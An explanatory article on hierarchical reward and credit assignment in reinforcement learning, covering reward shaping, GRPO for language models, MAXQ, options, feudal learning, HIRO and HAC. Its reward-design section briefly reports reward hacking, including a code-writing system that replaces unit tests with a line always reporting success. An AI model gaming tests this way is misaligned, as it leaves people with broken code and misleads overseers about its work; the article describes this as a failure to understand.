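# Hierarchical reward and training signals in AI systems

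## Rewards, credit assignment and the ways training signals can be nested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward. The textbook case has one learner and one reward, but many AI systems now train on several signals arranged in layers. A manager program may set goals for a worker program and reward it for reaching them, a slow search may adjust the reward that a faster learner receives, or a rule may divide the score for a finished task among the steps that led to it. Each layer, with its own reward, timescale or learner, is called a level. The vocabulary for these systems comes from the single-level case, so the definitions start there.

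### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the learner, usually called an agent, is in some state and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. For a robot in a maze, the state might be the cell it occupies, the actions the four directions of travel, and the reward 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and is now usually a neural network. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

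That sum, taken over one attempt or episode, is the return. Most work discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 after 20 steps adds about 0.82 to the return, and the same reward after 324 steps adds about 0.04.

Training relies heavily on two estimates. The value V(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s if it follows its current policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in that state and then follows the policy. The difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage of the action. If attempts from a junction in the maze earn 0.6 on average, and those that turn left earn 0.8, turning left has an advantage of 0.2. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. A common method for this is Proximal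 Policy Optimization (PPO), which also limits how much the policy can change in a single update.

### One score at the end of a long task

The maze robot earns nothing until it finds the exit, and many real tasks also give a reward only at the end. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of training methods for language models, cites a set-up in which attempts at SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A turn is one complete message or tool call by the model, and a token is a word or a piece of one. Suppose such an attempt is scored only at the end, 1 if the repair works and 0 if it fails. The agent makes a wrong tool call at turn 3, does everything else correctly, and scores 0. A method that uses only the final score penalizes the dozens of sound turns that followed as much as the mistake. Working out which earlier decisions caused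 a later outcome is called the credit assignment problem.

Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe two ways that delay makes the problem harder. The reward has to travel back along the whole sequence of actions, and the learner has to find out which of those actions mattered. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, shows how slowly the reward can travel. After each step it moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, b), where s′ is the next state and b ranges over the actions available there. If all estimates start at zero and the only reward comes at the end, the first success changes only the estimate for the last action. The next success along the same route changes the estimate for the action before it. In this simplest version, a route of 100 steps needs about 100 successes before the first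 action gets any credit. According to Aubret and colleagues, this problem originally motivated the use of hierarchies in reinforcement learning. If the learner chooses among courses of action that each last many steps, it makes fewer decisions, and the reward has less far to travel.

Zhang defines an action's credit as the difference in average final reward between two sets of runs. Every run starts from the exact situation just before the action, and the task is continued many times with that action and many times with a substitute. Records of past attempts cannot always replace these reruns. Suppose an agent uses tool A whenever a hidden setting is on and tool B whenever it is off, and every attempt succeeds. These records are consistent with A always working and B failing when the setting is on, which would make A the better tool. They are equally consistent with B always working and A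 failing when the setting is off, which would make B better. More data of the same sort would therefore not show even whether the credit is positive or negative. Zhang's proof has this structure, and the problem matters most for agents that act on web pages or software whose full state they cannot see.

### The designer's measure and the learner's reward

So far the reward has simply been given. In practice somebody chooses it, and the choice need not be a direct copy of what that person wants. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the two. Fitness, in their terms, is the measure by which the designer (or, for an animal, evolution) judges a whole lifetime of behaviour. The reward is the number that drives learning during that lifetime. For a given agent and a given range of environments, the optimal reward function is the one under which the agent, by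 learning, reaches the highest expected fitness:

r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)],

where h is the history of the agent learning under reward r in an environment drawn at random, and F is the fitness function. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, write the resulting reward design problem as four items: a model of the world with no reward in it, a set of candidate reward functions, a learning algorithm that turns a reward function into a policy, and a fitness function. In this version the designer has no formula for fitness to work from and can only submit a finished policy and receive its score.

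An experiment by Singh and colleagues shows that the best reward need not be fitness itself. Their agent lived for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating ended hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added one to fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with probability 0.1 on each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

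Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. The best gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, a thirst penalty of 0.04. Results were sensitive to the size of this penalty. Some reward functions made relief from thirst so valuable that the agent stayed hydrated but ate too rarely.

A small penalty for thirst helps because the agent has limited time to learn. With unlimited time, it could in principle discover the use of water from food rewards alone, but in a finite life the penalty gives it a signal much closer to the decision it has to make. The effect was clearer in a second experiment, where food appeared in closed boxes, but only in the second half of a life of 20,000 steps. The best reward function rewarded the agent for opening boxes from the start, so it was ready to eat when food arrived, while agents with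 the best fitness-based reward still had to learn what boxes were for. Both worlds were small enough for the researchers to search a whole grid of reward functions, which nobody can do for a large system.

A gap between reward and fitness can therefore help the designer, but it can also do harm. Reward hacking is gaining reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose, so that reward goes up and fitness does not. *Reward Function Design*, a forum post, gives two examples. In one, a boat in the racing game Coast Runners reached a high score in a way its designers did not want. In the other, a system that earns points when its code passes a set of unit tests, which are small automatic checks, replaces the tests with a line that always reports success. The reward in the second example looks reasonable because passing tests and writing correct code go together as long as the learner cannot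 edit the tests.

### Extra rewards that leave the task unchanged

Designers often add rewards for intermediate progress, a practice known as reward shaping, because a learner that receives only a final score may try actions for a long time before it earns anything. However, an agent that gets a bonus for making progress can run in circles to keep collecting the bonus without ever reaching the goal. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits this observation to Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998.

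An agent starts on an open grid, four steps from its goal. It receives +1 for each step towards the goal, nothing for a step away, and a further 1 for arrival. It can also circle through four cells whose distances from the goal are 4, 3, 2 and 3. Each lap has two steps towards the goal and two away, so it gives a reward of 2. With γ = 0.99, circling forever has a discounted return of about 50, while going straight to the goal has a return of about 5. The reward as written therefore favours circling over reaching the goal, and a better learning algorithm would only learn to circle sooner.

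Ng, Harada and Russell found the remedy in 1999. The designer first assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that says how promising the state is, and then adds to the ordinary reward, for each move from s to s′, the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Let the potential in the example be minus the distance to the goal. When γ = 1, a step towards the goal earns +1 as before, but a step away now earns −1. The lap earns +1, +1, −1, −1, which sums to zero.

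Discounting complicates the loop slightly. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, give the discounted sum around a loop of L steps as (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the state at which it begins. For the lap above, with γ = 0.99 and a potential of −4 at the start, this is a gain of about 0.16. The agent cannot profit from it, because the lap also delays the shaping reward still to come on the way to the goal, and the delay costs exactly as much. Over a whole episode of T steps nearly all the terms cancel. Each potential in the middle enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives in the state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. What remains is

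γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential of the final state is zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which is 4 in the example, with or without the lap. Every policy gains the same constant, so the ranking of policies does not change. Khabibullaev and Dandekar report that, according to the 1999 theorem, no other form of shaping can guarantee this without further knowledge of how the environment works and gives rewards.

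The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025), the potential must be zero in every terminal state and also in the state before a training run stops at a fixed number of steps. Otherwise, there is a leftover term that depends on where the agent finished.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested both kinds of bonus with PPO on nine-by-nine grid mazes. In one group of 20 runs, agents received a bonus for progress with no penalty for steps away, and none learned the task. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells earned about 2 in discounted return, the same order of magnitude as reaching the goal. Proper potentials did better, though unevenly. On a maze with a line of lava, a potential based on the length of the shortest open path sped up learning, while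 one based on straight-line distance brought no clear benefit. The straight-line potential also led to more than twice as many deaths in the lava early in training, because the potential is zero at terminal states. Halfway along the route, where the potential was about −0.5, a step into the lava therefore earned about +0.5, against about +0.12 for the best step towards the goal. An agent early in training responds to rewards step by step, even though dying was never the best policy over a whole episode.

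The 1999 guarantee thus concerns which policy is best and doesn't ensure that a learner will find it. In a simpler grid, Müller and Kudenko used the optimal value function as the potential, which should be the best guidance available. Q-learning still failed to settle within 100,000 steps when its initial estimates were all 1 or all −1. Shaping is also narrower than the reward search of Singh and colleagues, who allowed candidate rewards that could change the optimal policy and judged them only by the resulting fitness.

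### How language models learn from rewards

A language model produces text one token at a time, and reinforcement learning applies to this process with little change. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability distribution over possible next tokens. For a model that uses tools over many turns, researchers often treat a whole turn as one action. A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, from prompt to final result.

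The reward has come from two main sources. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI's InstructGPT established in 2022. People compare responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. PPO then trains the language model to raise that score. In reward design terms, the reward model is a learned proxy for those people's judgement, and its errors can give a response a higher score than it deserves.

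Automatically checked answers came into wide use a few years later. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one and returns 1 or 0, so no reward model is needed. Zhang traces the shift to systems such as DeepSeek-R1, which learned to write long reasoning when trained on rewards of this kind. These are outcome rewards, which score only the final result, whereas process rewards score intermediate steps. Checking answers removes one source of error but makes credit assignment harder. RLHF responses ran to about 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on problems from the AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, and receives only one bit of information per attempt.

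DeepSeek-R1's developers used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need a separate network to estimate values. The model attempts the same prompt several times, and the group's mean reward serves as the baseline. The advantage of each attempt is its reward minus this baseline, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model attempts a problem four times and earns rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, and each reward lies 0.5 from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. It copies each advantage to every token of that attempt. If the first attempt contained an algebra slip that the model later noticed and corrected, the tokens of the slip still receive +1. If the third attempt was sound until its last line, the sound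 reasoning still receives −1. When all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to learning.

Zhang calls this uniform credit a crude approximation that still works for shorter trajectories. Over many prompts, steps that tend to appear in successful attempts gain credit more often than they lose it, and the errors partly average out. There are many more errors to average out when an attempt runs to 100,000 tokens and includes dozens of tool calls. Much recent work therefore tries to assign credit more finely, and Zhang's survey counts 56 methods for doing so between January 2024 and July 2026.

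### Five kinds of nesting

Researchers use the word "hierarchical" for several different arrangements. Qian and colleagues, who mean by it separate rewards for choosing subtasks and for carrying them out, note that other authors use it for the relative importance of several ordinary rewards. A single system can also combine more than one arrangement, as when a model that delegates work to other models also has to divide credit among its own tokens. Five kinds of nesting cover the systems in the sections that follow:

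- Subtasks in time: a higher policy chooses a subtask and a lower policy carries it out over several steps, either as an option, which has its own stopping rule, or for a pseudo-reward, which the lower policy earns by completing the subtask.
- Ranked reward components: a designer puts several rewards for the same behaviour in order of importance, so that the lesser ones count mainly where the greater ones leave the matter undecided.
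- Inner and outer loops: an inner loop trains a learner on a given objective, and a slower outer loop adjusts that training according to the results.
- Units of text: the score for a whole attempt passes down to its turns, then to segments within a turn, and finally to single tokens.
- Agents that direct agents: an orchestrator divides a task among sub-agents, and the training method has to settle how much of the joint result each of them earned.

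## The taxi problem: separate rewards for separate subtasks

A simulated taxi on a small grid is a standard example of a task with subtasks. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 1999) used it to present MAXQ, a method that splits a task into subtasks and divides its value function to match. The grid has 25 squares, four of which are marked red, green, blue and yellow. In each episode, the taxi starts on a random square, and a passenger waits at a random marked square and wants to go to one of the four, occasionally the same one. The taxi has to drive to the passenger, pick them up, drive to the destination and drop them off.

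The taxi has six actions: a move in each of the four directions, Pickup and Putdown. Every action has a reward of −1, a delivery adds 20, and an attempt to pick up or put down in the wrong place has a reward of −10. The passenger can be at any of the four locations or in the taxi, and there are four destinations, so the task has 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. A flat learner, one without a hierarchy, has to estimate a value for each action in each state, or 3,000 values.

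Dietterich divided the task into four subtasks:

- Root is the whole task, and chooses between Get and Put.
- Get brings the taxi to the passenger and picks the passenger up, using Navigate and Pickup.
- Put brings the taxi to the destination and puts the passenger down, using Navigate and Putdown.
- Navigate(t) drives to a marked location t, using the four moves.

The subtasks work like subroutines in a computer program. Root calls Get, Get calls Navigate, and Navigate keeps control until the taxi reaches its target. Control then returns to Get. For each subtask, the programmer supplies a rule for when it ends, a list of the actions and subtasks it may call, and a pseudo-reward that indicates how desirable each possible end state is. The algorithm then learns a policy for each subtask.

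### How the value of the task divides

Let V(i, s) be the expected return from state s until subtask i ends. Suppose the policy for i begins by calling a child a, which may be another subtask or a single action. The child runs for N steps and ends in state s′. The rewards for subtask i then fall into two groups, those that arrive while the child is running and those that arrive afterwards:

V(i, s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴺ⁻¹r_N₋₁] + E[γᴺV(i, s′)].

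The first group is the child's own value, V(a, s). Dietterich's name for the second is the completion function, C(i, s, a), the expected return from finishing subtask i once the child has ended. The value of calling a from within i is therefore

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a).

If a is a single action, V(a, s) is its expected immediate reward. If a is a subtask, the same equation applies one level down, so the value of the whole task becomes a sum of completion terms plus the reward for one action.

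Dietterich works this out for a state in which the taxi is one move south of the red location, where the passenger is waiting to go to blue. The best policy takes one move to reach the passenger, one action for the pickup, seven moves to reach blue and one action for the putdown. These ten actions cost 10 and the delivery earns 20, so without discounting the state has a value of 10. The hierarchy reaches the same number from the bottom up:

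| Subtask | Child it calls | Value of the child | Completion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate(red) | North | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Get | Navigate(red) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Root | Get | −2 | +12 | +10 |

The completion term for Navigate is 0 because the single move north finishes it. Get still requires the pickup, which has a reward of −1, and Root still requires a delivery, which has a total penalty of 8 and a reward of 20.

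The total at one level becomes the child's value at the level above, which passes credit up the hierarchy. Root treats the −2 from Get as the immediate reward for a single action. When a child ends, the algorithm moves its estimate of C(i, s, a) towards γᴺV(i, s′). Root therefore learns from two decisions, Get and Put, while a flat learner would have to pass the delivery reward back through ten decisions.

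### Options: a higher level that collects the environment's reward

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define a more general kind of course of action, called an option. An option has three parts: a set of states in which it can start, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and a stopping rule β(s), the probability that it ends on reaching state s. An option for opening a door, for example, can start wherever there is a door, has a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, and stops when the door is open. A single action is an option that always stops after one step.

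In an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of a reinforcement learning task, every action takes one step. A semi-Markov decision process allows actions of different lengths. Sutton and colleagues show that any Markov decision process with a fixed set of options is a semi-Markov decision process for a policy that chooses among those options and runs each one to its end. If option o starts in state s and ends k steps later in s′, the higher level receives the discounted sum of the environment's rewards along the way,

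r = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k,

and Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s, o) towards r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′), where o′ ranges over the options available in s′. With γ = 0.9, an option that takes three steps at −1 each gives the higher level a reward of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, and the value of the next state counts at 0.9³, or about 0.73.

The higher level thus needs no separately designed reward. In the basic version, the lower level needs no reward either, because the programmer has already written the options' policies. Dietterich regards this as a drawback, since a complete policy for a real subtask can be hard to write. With MAXQ, the programmer specifies only the stopping rule and the pseudo-reward, and the algorithm learns the policy.

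Sutton and colleagues showed that options can speed up planning and learning in a grid of four connected rooms. They gave the agent two options in each room, one for walking to each exit, and put the goal in a doorway. They computed the value of each square by repeated sweeps over the grid. Accurate values spread from the goal by one square per sweep with single moves, but with the exit options they covered the adjacent rooms after one sweep and the whole grid after two. In a separate test with Q-learning, the agent reached the goal much sooner with options, even in its first episode.

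The benefit depended on where the goal was. When the researchers moved it to the middle of a room, an agent with only the exit options could reach it only by chance on the way to a door. In the long run, this agent did worse than agents that could also choose single moves.

### Feudal learning: a manager that pays its worker

Options and MAXQ both pass the environment's reward up to the higher level. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1992) also let the higher level set the reward for the level below. A manager gives its worker a command and rewards the worker for carrying it out. The worker may itself manage another level, and only the lowest level acts in the world. *Feudal Q-learning* outlines a two-level version. The manager uses the environment's reward to learn which command to give in each state, and the worker learns which action to take given the state and the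 command.

Under reward hiding, one of Dayan and Hinton's two rules for this arrangement, a manager rewards a worker for completing its command whether or not this helps with the manager's own task. If a manager orders a move south when the goal is to the east, a worker that goes south is rewarded, and one that disobeys and happens to find the goal gets nothing. This lets the lower level become good at moving around the maze before the system has ever reached the goal. Reward hiding also prevents a manager's mistake from teaching the worker that moving south was a failure.

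Information hiding limits what each level can observe. A worker receives its manager's command but not the command that the manager received from above. A higher manager doesn't observe how the manager below it carried out its task. Each manager also observes the world only at the scale of its own choices, so one that directs movement between quarters of a maze ignores individual squares. Every manager still needs information about whether its worker completed the task and how much effort this took.

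Dayan and Hinton tested the scheme on a maze of 32 by 32 squares. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into four, and so on, with a manager for each region. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west to a neighbouring region, or a search for the goal within the current one. The top level could only order a search, and the lowest level could only move. When the agent crossed into a new region, a manager updated its estimates only if the levels below had carried out their orders.

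At first the feudal system took more steps to reach the goal than standard Q-learning. Many low-level actions did not produce the movement the higher levels had ordered, and managers had to learn not to order impossible moves or searches in the wrong region. The system then improved much faster, because a manager that had placed the goal in one part of the maze could send the agent straight there. When the researchers moved the goal, the system was slow again until it stopped searching the old location. What it had already learned about getting around the maze then helped it find the new one. Tests on mazes of other sizes suggested that the advantage came sooner on more complex tasks. Dayan and Hinton advise caution about these results, since they did little to tune the learning settings.

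Dayan and Hinton also acknowledge that a worker has to learn every task its manager might set, including useless ones, so their feudal method suits environments whose goals change. They add that hiding information from the manager can make the higher-level task insoluble if the outcome depends on the hidden details. Dietterich reports that MAXQ performed better on their task. In his account, a feudal manager chooses using only the values learned at its own level, whereas MAXQ adds the reward expected at the lower levels to the reward expected while finishing the task.

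### When each subtask is optimal but the whole is not

Any hierarchy rules out some policies. For example, the taxi's Navigate subtask cannot pick anyone up, and after Root calls Get, Root has to wait until Get ends. Dietterich therefore distinguishes two standards of optimality. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it has the highest return of all policies that fit the hierarchy. It is recursively optimal if the policy for each subtask is the best one for that subtask's own rewards, given the policies of its children. Either can be worse than the best policy without a hierarchy, and a recursively optimal policy can be worse than a hierarchically optimal one.

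A room with two exits shows the difference. A robot in the room receives a reward of -1 for every step. Exit A is 3 steps from the robot and 10 from the goal, while exit B is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the goal. The programmer defines one subtask for leaving the room, with a pseudo-reward of 0 at both exits, and another for reaching the goal from outside.

The best policy for leaving the room takes exit A, because its return is −3, compared with −5 for exit B. The robot then needs 13 steps in total, while the route through exit B takes 9. The hierarchy allows both routes, so the hierarchically optimal policy uses exit B, while the recursively optimal one uses exit A. More training won't help, because the policy for leaving the room is already optimal for the reward it receives. Root can't correct this either, because it can only call the subtask, not choose the exit.

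According to Dietterich, earlier researchers missed this problem because they worked with subtasks that could end in only one state. The ordinary taxi task avoids it for a similar reason. Wherever the taxi starts, Get ends with the passenger on board at the passenger's original location, so the fastest way to finish Get is also the best start for the delivery.

### What pseudo-rewards can repair

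The programmer can correct the choice of exit by setting each pseudo-reward to the value of the remaining journey, −10 at exit A and −4 at exit B. Leaving by A is then worth −3 − 10 = −13 and leaving by B is worth −5 − 4 = −9, so the best policy for the subtask agrees with the best policy for the whole task. A pseudo-reward is meant to change which policy is best for the subtask, unlike potential-based shaping, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

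A rough guess at the pseudo-rewards may work from some squares and fail from others. Suppose the programmer sets them to −3 at A and 0 at B. From the original square, B has the higher total, −5 against −6 for A. But from a square 1 step from A and 6 from B, A has the higher total, −4 against −6, although the full route through A takes 11 steps and the one through B takes 10. The choice is right from every square only if the gap between the two pseudo-rewards equals the true difference of 6.

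To set pseudo-rewards correctly, the programmer therefore has to know the value of every state in which a subtask can end, which is much of what the learner was supposed to find out. In 1995, Dean and Lin published a way to learn these values. Their algorithm starts with guesses, solves all the subtasks, uses the solution to revise the guesses, and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but Dietterich notes that solving the hierarchy repeatedly is not always faster than solving the original task without a hierarchy. A programmer can also define several copies of a subtask with different pseudo-rewards and let the level above choose between them. Dietterich used a simpler rule in his own experiments. End states that achieve the subgoal get a pseudo-reward of 0, and the rest get a large penalty, such as −100.

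A pseudo-reward also has to stay inside its subtask. In the corrected example, leaving by exit B earns a real reward of −5 and a pseudo-reward of −4. Root already counts −4 for the rest of the journey, so if the pseudo-reward were passed up along with the real reward, Root would value the route at −13 instead of −9. MAXQ therefore keeps two completion functions for each subtask. One includes the pseudo-reward and is used to select the subtask's actions, while the other leaves it out and supplies the value that the parent uses.

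Mistakes in the stopping rules can do more damage than a poor choice of exit. Dietterich describes two connected rooms in which the subtask for the second room ends successfully when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot walks back into the first room. The subtask for the first room then sends it out again, and the robot loops forever. In a larger maze, a subtask for leaving a corridor had a similar weakness. Unless its goal specified a different intersection, the quickest way to complete it was to take one step back to where the robot had come from. Both are small cases of reward hacking, in which the lower level earns full reward for its subtask while the whole task makes no progress.

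### Why Dietterich accepted the weaker standard

Dietterich aimed for recursive optimality, even though it can give worse policies, because it lets the algorithm solve each subtask independently of the parent task that called it. Get and Put both require driving to a marked location, and the best route does not depend on whether the passenger is on board. The taxi can therefore learn Navigate once and use it for both.

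A hierarchically optimal policy generally cannot offer this. In the example with two exits, the best exit depends on where the goal is, so the policy for leaving the room has to take the goal's location into account. The same holds for anything else outside the room that affects the value of an exit. A policy rewarded only for leaving quickly may lead to the wrong exit, but it depends only on the robot's position and stays the same for every goal.

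Ignoring irrelevant information in this way, which Dietterich calls state abstraction, makes MAXQ practical for the taxi. Without it, the hierarchy has to store 14,000 values, more than four times as many as the flat learner, because each subtask keeps its own table for all 500 states. Navigate alone accounts for 8,000 of these. Once it ignores the passenger, it needs only 400, one for each combination of four moves, 25 squares and four targets. Root's completion function for Get needs only 16 values, one for each pair of the passenger's starting location and destination, because the taxi's original square no longer matters when Get has ended. All the safe abstractions together reduce the total to 632 values.

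Rewards are hard to predict when they depend on information that a subtask ignores. In one variation, the taxi has a fuel tank, and running out before the delivery earns a reward of −20. The fuel level should matter to Root, which decides when to refuel, but not to Navigate, which only finds a route. However, the penalty arrives during a move, while Navigate is in control. Without the fuel level, Navigate can't predict whether the same move from the same square will earn −1 or −21. Dietterich calls this the hierarchical credit assignment problem. His solution is for the designer to split the reward by hand, so that Navigate receives the −1 for each move and Root receives the fuel penalty. He found this easy in all the problems he studied, but left open how an algorithm could do it.

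### Results against flat Q-learning

Dietterich made the taxi task harder for his main experiment. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. Once the taxi had picked up the passenger and moved one square away, the passenger changed destination with probability 0.3. He compared flat Q-learning with three versions of MAXQ, tuned each one separately and averaged 100 runs.

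All versions of MAXQ did better than flat Q-learning at the start, since the hierarchy rules out many pointless actions, such as trying to put down a passenger who is not in the taxi. Without state abstraction, however, MAXQ took longer than flat Q-learning to converge. With state abstraction, MAXQ reached the hierarchically optimal level after about 40,000 steps, while flat Q-learning needed roughly twice as many. Most of the gain in this task therefore came from letting subtasks ignore parts of the state.

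Flat Q-learning later overtook the purely hierarchical version. When the passenger changed destination, the hierarchical taxi was slow to respond because it had committed to a subtask, while the flat learner could turn at once. To fix this, Dietterich kept the learned values but made the taxi reconsider its choice of subtask more and more often during training, until it did so after every action. Performance dropped temporarily because the taxi entered states for which it had poor estimates, then rose to the optimal level.

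Options benefit from the same idea. Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent never lowers its expected return by dropping an option whenever switching has a higher value. In their example, an agent that had to reach each landmark before heading to the next took 600 steps to reach its goal. An agent that could switch earlier took 474, and the best possible route took 425.

Dietterich also tested MAXQ on two mazes. In a 10-by-10 maze where any square could be the goal, MAXQ with state abstraction converged about three times as fast as flat Q-learning, but flat Q-learning's final routes were about one step shorter than MAXQ's best. The other maze was a much larger network of corridors and intersections where MAXQ could ignore almost no information. MAXQ stored 52,043 values there, compared with fewer than 16,704 for flat Q-learning, but still converged about ten times faster, probably because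 its subtasks, such as following a wall until it ended, already contained much of the solution. The two learners also explored differently, so the hierarchy may not account for the whole difference. Dietterich wrote all these subtasks by hand, whereas later systems such as HIRO let the manager learn what subgoals to set.

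## HIRO: a manager that learns to set subgoals for a worker

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes HIRO, a system in which a second learner, rather than a programmer, defines the subtasks. HIRO has two policies that learn at the same time. A manager sets a new subgoal every ten steps, and a worker chooses an action at every step.

The main tests of HIRO used a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. It moves by applying torques to its joints, and it observes its own position, the angles of its limbs and their speeds. In the Ant Maze task, the robot has 500 steps to get from one end of a corridor to the other. The corridor starts at (0, 0), runs east to (16, 0), north to (16, 16) and back west to (0, 16).

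The environment's reward at each step is minus the straight-line distance to the target. If the target is at the far end, the reward is −16 at the start, drops to −22.6 at the first corner, and returns to −16 only at the second corner, two-thirds of the way along. A learner that follows the immediate reward will therefore stay near the start.

### One cycle of subgoal and reward

The manager's action is a vector g, the change it wants in the robot's state. The worker's reward is minus the distance between the state it reaches and the state the manager wanted:

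r = −‖s_t + g_t − s_{t+1}‖.

Because g is relative to the robot's current state, it has to change as the robot moves. Between the manager's decisions, a fixed rule updates it:

g_{t+1} = s_t + g_t − s_{t+1}.

This keeps the target in the same place for all ten steps.

Suppose the robot is at (0, 0) and the manager chooses g = (2, 0), two units east. After one step the robot is at (0.2, 0.1). The remaining change is (1.8, −0.1), so the worker's reward is −1.80. After the second step the robot is at (0.5, 0), with (1.5, 0) remaining and a reward of −1.50. By the tenth step it has reached (1.6, 0.3), 0.5 from the target, so the reward is −0.50. The manager then chooses a new subgoal from there.

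The manager receives only the environment's rewards, which sum to about −159 over the same ten steps if the target is at the far end of the corridor. It then stores one record containing the starting position (0, 0), the subgoal (2, 0), this total and the final position (1.6, 0.3). The manager uses Q-learning on such records to learn which subgoals lead to high returns, much as a higher level learns to choose among options.

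In the full system, a subgoal also includes the robot's height and the angles of its limbs, so the manager can specify a posture as well as a place. The worker never receives the task's reward, consistent with Dayan and Hinton's rule of reward hiding. Its own reward is informative from the first step, long before the robot gets near the exit.

### Why old records mislead the manager

HIRO learns off-policy, which means that it stores past experience, up to 200,000 records for each level, and trains on it repeatedly. Reusing this experience saves a lot of time in the simulator, but it causes a problem for the manager because the worker keeps changing.

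Early in training, the worker can barely walk. The manager sets the subgoal (2, 0), the robot stumbles to (0.1, 0.6), and the manager stores this result. Later the worker learns to reach (2, 0) almost every time, but the old record still links that subgoal to (0.1, 0.6). A manager that trains on this record will undervalue a subgoal that now works well. For the manager, it is as if the rules of the environment have changed, a problem known as non-stationarity. Learners that discard their data after each update are less affected, but they generally need much more experience.

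HIRO keeps the old records and changes the subgoals in them. For each record, it looks for a subgoal that would make the current worker behave as the old worker did. The score of a candidate subgoal g̃ is, up to a constant,

−½ Σ ‖a_i − μ(s_i, g̃_i)‖²,

where a_i is the action the old worker took at step i, and μ(s_i, g̃_i) is the action the current worker would choose in the same state under the candidate subgoal. HIRO compares ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change of state that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that change.

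In the example, suppose the current worker's actions for the subgoal (2, 0) differ from the recorded ones by a total squared distance of 6, while those for (0.1, 0.6) differ by 0.8. The scores are −3 and −0.4, so HIRO relabels the record with (0.1, 0.6) and leaves the reward and final state unchanged. The recorded actions are now close to what the current worker would do when given the recorded subgoal.

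The correction is approximate because all ten candidates may fit poorly. Nachum and colleagues also tried importance weighting, a standard statistical correction that weights each record by how likely the current worker is to repeat the recorded actions. This method is unbiased, but it did not work well in practice because the weights varied too much.

### Hierarchical Actor-Critic: training as if the worker were already perfect

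Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) independently developed another solution, Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*. HAC trains each level as if the levels below it had already finished learning.

Suppose the worker has up to five actions to reach each subgoal. The manager proposes a state g₀, but the robot ends up in state s₁. HAC replaces g₀ with s₁ in the record, as if the manager had proposed s₁ and a perfect worker had reached it. The manager's reward is −1 if the robot has not reached the final goal and 0 if it has. Because this reward does not depend on the worker's route, the record stays valid however the worker changes.

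A robot that never reaches the goal would earn only −1. HAC therefore also stores copies of the records, with the goal replaced by a state the robot did reach. If the attempt ended in s₅, the copies use s₅ as the goal, and the last one has a reward of 0. The learner then has at least one success to generalise from in every attempt.

Even with both changes, the manager trains only on records of subgoals that the robot reached within five actions, so nothing corrects its estimates for distant ones. If it overestimates the value of a distant subgoal, it will keep choosing that subgoal. HAC deals with this by testing 30% of subgoals. During a test, the lower levels act without the random noise they normally use to explore. If they still miss the subgoal, the manager receives a penalty of −5, matching the five-action limit.

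A subgoal that is out of reach gets a value near −5, while the value of one that the worker can already reach is unaffected. If a subgoal is within reach but the worker hasn't mastered it, its value falls between the two. This value stays closer to the one for a perfect worker because tests are less frequent than ordinary records.

When Levy and colleagues removed the tests, managers learned to set impossible subgoals and gave them high values. When the researchers instead penalised every missed subgoal, including those missed because of exploration noise, performance also fell, probably because managers set subgoals that were too close. Dayan and Hinton's managers also had to learn not to give impossible orders. The difficulty in HAC is penalising those orders without discouraging ambitious ones that the worker could soon carry out.

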